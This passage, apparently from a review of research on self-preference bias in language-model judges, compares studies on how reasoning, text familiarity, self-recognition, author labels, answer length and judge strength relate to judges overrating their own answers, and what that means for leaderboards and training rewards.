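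The result for long reasoning is harder to interpret because the judge changes too. The extra training may let a model solve problems that the original model got wrong, so if the new models judged their own answers, they were judging different mistakes. If they instead judged the original models' answers, those answers weren't strictly their own.

Roytburg and colleagues tested ordinary written reasoning with their replacement control, which subtracts a judge's votes for other models' wrong answers from its votes for its own. These are the averages for the five judges they tested both ways, calculated from their published results:

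| Test | Votes for own wrong answers, without → with reasoning (%) | Difference after the control, without → with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.8 → 36.9 | 2.1 → 8.5 |
| Factual questions (MMLU) | 56.3 → 60.2 | 12.8 → 2.7 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 30.9 → 28.7 | 4.8 → 2.1 |

In mathematics, reasoning hardly changed how often judges voted for their own wrong answers, but it made them better at rejecting other models' wrong answers, so the gap between votes for their own and others' wrong answers grew. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. On factual questions, reasoning made judges slightly more likely to accept their own wrong answers and much more likely to accept other models', so the gap shrank. Roytburg and colleagues describe the factual results as a rise in self-preference, which fits the raw votes but not the gap after their control.

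The runs with reasoning contain roughly three to nine times as many cases as the runs without it, so some of these changes could come from the choice of cases. The results still give little reason to expect reasoning to reliably reduce self-preference, even in pairwise comparison.

For rubric scoring on IFEval, Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before deciding whether an answer met a criterion. Their ratio compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own answers with how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' answers. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, with 95% confidence intervals that all run from below 1 to above 2.5. Claude's was 0.98 at its default setting and between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three set effort levels. Its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

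These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measure different things. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 36% of its own failures and 37% of other models' failures without reasoning, but 23% and 15% with reasoning. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the judge has improved, because it accepts fewer of its own mistakes. But the ratio of the first rate to the second rises from 0.97 to 1.53, because the judge has improved more on other models' failures. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

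### Familiar text

One explanation for self-preference is that judges favour text that they find predictable. Researchers measure predictability with *perplexity*:

$$\mathrm{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model assigned to token *i* given everything before it. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model, and a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model.

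Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of chatbot answers by their difference in perplexity. Within each group, they compared how often judges and people each chose a given answer. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Most judges favoured them to a similar degree whether or not one of the answers was their own. The team concluded that familiarity, rather than authorship, probably causes self-preference.

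That conclusion is limited because they could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. Also, oasst-pythia-12b was one of the four models that favoured familiar text more than people did, yet it undervalued its own answers, so something besides familiarity must have affected its choices.

In rubric scoring, Pombal and colleagues divided the answers that each open judge assessed into four equal groups by perplexity, then calculated the bias ratio within each group. If familiarity explained all of the bias, the ratios should be close to 1. In the most familiar group, they were:

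| Test | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89–1.03 |
| HealthBench (medical chat) | 1.03 | 1.01–1.06 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10–2.61 |

Bias therefore remained among the most familiar answers on two of the three tests, though on HealthBench it was tiny. Few of the judges' own answers fell into the less familiar groups, so the ratios for those groups are too uncertain to support a conclusion. For example, one ratio is 17.6, with an interval from 0 to 44.

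Even the programming result doesn't rule out familiarity as an explanation. A quarter of all the answers is a broad group, and the judge's own answers may well be the most familiar ones in it. Awuni and colleagues found that predictability could account for 61% of the effect in pairwise tests of family preference, which also suggests that familiarity is a partial explanation.

Chae and colleagues use scores to argue against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. In their test with lists of story ingredients, each model's habits were recognisable enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A judge's own selections should therefore have seemed familiar, yet the team's controls removed the average preference for them. This is weak evidence about answers that a model writes itself, because the team inferred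 familiarity from the models' habits rather than from perplexity, and the judges hadn't written any of the sentences.

### Self-recognition

The link that Panickssery and colleagues found between self-recognition and self-preference also appears in the rubric results of Pombal and colleagues. These are the bias ratios for nine open judges, split by whether they recognised their own answers:

| Test | Own answers that the judge recognised | Own answers that it didn't recognise |
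|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

The ratio is higher for recognised answers on all three tests, although the difference on IFEval could be due to chance. On HealthBench, judges treated the answers they recognised as their own about as generously as other models' answers, and were stricter with their own answers when they didn't recognise them, so the higher ratio there doesn't indicate favouritism.

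The pattern also doesn't show that recognition causes the bias. A judge may label code as its own because it looks right, then pass it for the same reason. One could test this by looking at other models' answers that a judge wrongly labels as its own. If recognition matters, the judge should overrate those too.

### Author names

Ansari and colleagues found that naming the model that wrote each answer slightly reduced judges' average bias on 200 of their medical questions. The opposite might be expected if recognition increases bias. They measured rank bias, which is how much higher judges place their own answers than other judges do. Adding names to every answer on the list lowered the average from 1.24 places to 1.15, a change of −0.094 places (95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040), or only about 8% of the bias. After the team corrected for testing eight judges, the change was statistically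 significant only for Claude Opus 5.

The names could have reduced the bias without making any judge less inclined to favour its own answers. They give all the judges the same information, including any reputation the judges associate with each model. If all the judges ranked purely by reputation and agreed on the reputations, their lists would be identical and the average rank bias would be zero.

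Chae and colleagues found a clear effect in the opposite direction with pointwise scoring, where judges rated one selection of story ingredients at a time from 1 to 7. The researchers labelled each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", without naming any models, and half the labels were false. To keep quality similar, they paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally when it saw no labels.

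Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's. Who had really made the selection made almost no difference:

| Real source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled "own" than when they were labelled "other". Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of "own" selections and lowered those of "other" selections. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly raised only the "own" scores, and GPT-5.5 clearly lowered only the "other" scores. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the "other" scores more.

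The effect also depended on what the judges were scoring. When the same team repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

One team used real model names on medical answers, while the other used anonymous labels on lists of story ingredients, and most of the judges were different too. The results therefore don't show that names reduce bias in rankings and increase it in scores. To test the effect of format, researchers would need to use the same answers, labels and judges in both formats.

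### Longer answers

The link between length and self-preference differs even within a single format. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, doubling the length was associated with 0.54 places less self-preference for single answers, but 0.24 to 0.33 places more for conversations.

In the rubric tests by Pombal and colleagues, the bias ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of judges' own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter. The ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench and showed no trend on IFEval. Long programs may be harder to check, which would give a biased judge more chances to overlook its own mistakes.

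### Stronger judges

Chen and colleagues found that models that scored higher on a test were more likely to pick their own wrong answers, especially in mathematics and on factual questions. Some of this trend remains after the replacement control. On factual questions, the differences that Roytburg and colleagues report for the five Qwen2.5 judges rise with size. They are 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points, in order from the 3-billion-parameter model to the largest. But in mathematics, none of the four Llama judges favoured its own wrong answers after the control, whatever its size.

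The published results let us look for the same trend in rubric scoring and ranking. The correlations below compare the models' order by answer quality with their order by bias. A value of 1 would mean that the better a model's answers, the more it favours itself.

| Format and test | Judges | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scoring, IFEval | 12 | 0.4 |
| Rubric scoring, LiveCodeBench | 12 | 0.4 |
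| Rubric scoring, HealthBench | 12 | 0.7 |
| HealthBench, compared only with models of similar quality | 12 | 0.3 |
| Ranking, medical questions | 8 | 0.5 |

All five correlations are positive, but with so few judges, only the correlation of 0.7 is unlikely to be due to chance. It drops to 0.3 when the ratio compares each judge's treatment of its own answers with its treatment of answers by similarly good models. Ansari and colleagues say that rank bias does not follow the quality of a model's answers, but eight judges are too few to show whether it does.

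One reason for the drop may be that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. On LiveCodeBench, 65% of GPT-5's failed checks were in programs that the 12 judges assessed with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still above 7 in three of the four groups they highlight, and zero in the easiest. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of GPT-5's bias, but it could explain some of the general trend.

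The correlation between a judge's strength and its bias also depends on what "stronger" means. On HealthBench, the correlation is slightly negative, at −0.2, if a stronger judge is one that agrees more often with the reference verdicts, rather than one that writes better answers. A more accurate judge is therefore not necessarily more biased.

### A leaderboard built on win rates

Of the eight models that Ansari and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Terra would be a poor choice as the only judge for a medical leaderboard that ranks models by win rate. Its rankings give its own answers a much higher win rate than the other judges' rankings do, even though it seems the least likely of the eight to favour itself based on the judges' scores alone.

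The scores give the wrong sign for Terra, so a developer who used them to correct the leaderboard would raise Terra's inflated result even further. They also give a misleading idea of size:

| Judge | Score bias (points) | Win rate from its own rankings | Win rate implied by the other judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.32 | 89.5% | 47% | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.75 | 93.7% | 62% | 32 |
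| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.64 | 30.2% | 20% | 10 |

Sol has half of Qwen's score bias, but its gap in win rate is four times as large. Across all eight judges, the orderings by score bias and by rank bias are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.1. A developer who relies on only one of these measures could easily reject a fairly safe judge and choose one of the worst.

Although labels clearly affected scores in the study by Chae and colleagues, hiding the models' names would not solve the developer's problem, because the names were already hidden when Sol and Terra produced these win rates. Hiding names may still be sensible for other reasons, such as preventing judges from relying on reputation.

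### A training reward built on scores

Pairwise results can be just as misleading when a model scores its own answers during training. Several common training methods reward an answer for scoring above the average of the model's answers to the same question. If the model gives each of its four answers to a medical question 0.4 points too many, the average also rises by 0.4, so the rewards don't change. The model's answers compete only with each other, so a finding that it usually prefers its own wrong answers to a rival's correct ones wouldn't show whether this reward is sound.

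The important question is whether the model overrates some of its own answers more than others. Pombal and colleagues found signs of this on HealthBench, where judges were especially prone to give their own answers undeserved credit on criteria about emergency referrals. In terms of odds, the effect of self-preference was about 2.2 times as large on those criteria as on criteria without an assigned theme (95% interval 1.2 to 3.9).

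One of the four answers might tell a patient with chest pain to go to hospital while another doesn't. If the judge passes both on that criterion, they receive the same credit for it, so training doesn't push the model towards the safer answer. A larger bonus would do less harm if the judge gave it equally to all four answers.

A remedy that works in one setting may not work for the reward either. Replacing a single judge with the majority verdict of five reduced GPT-5's bias ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.2 to 4.2. On IFEval, where the judges also used rubrics, none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance. More reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 a more accurate judge, so it might still improve the reward even if the bias ratio stays the same or rises.

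Pombal and colleagues haven't tested their warning about self-preference in training. A useful test would have the model score its own good and bad answers, then check whether it overrates the bad ones more than the good ones.
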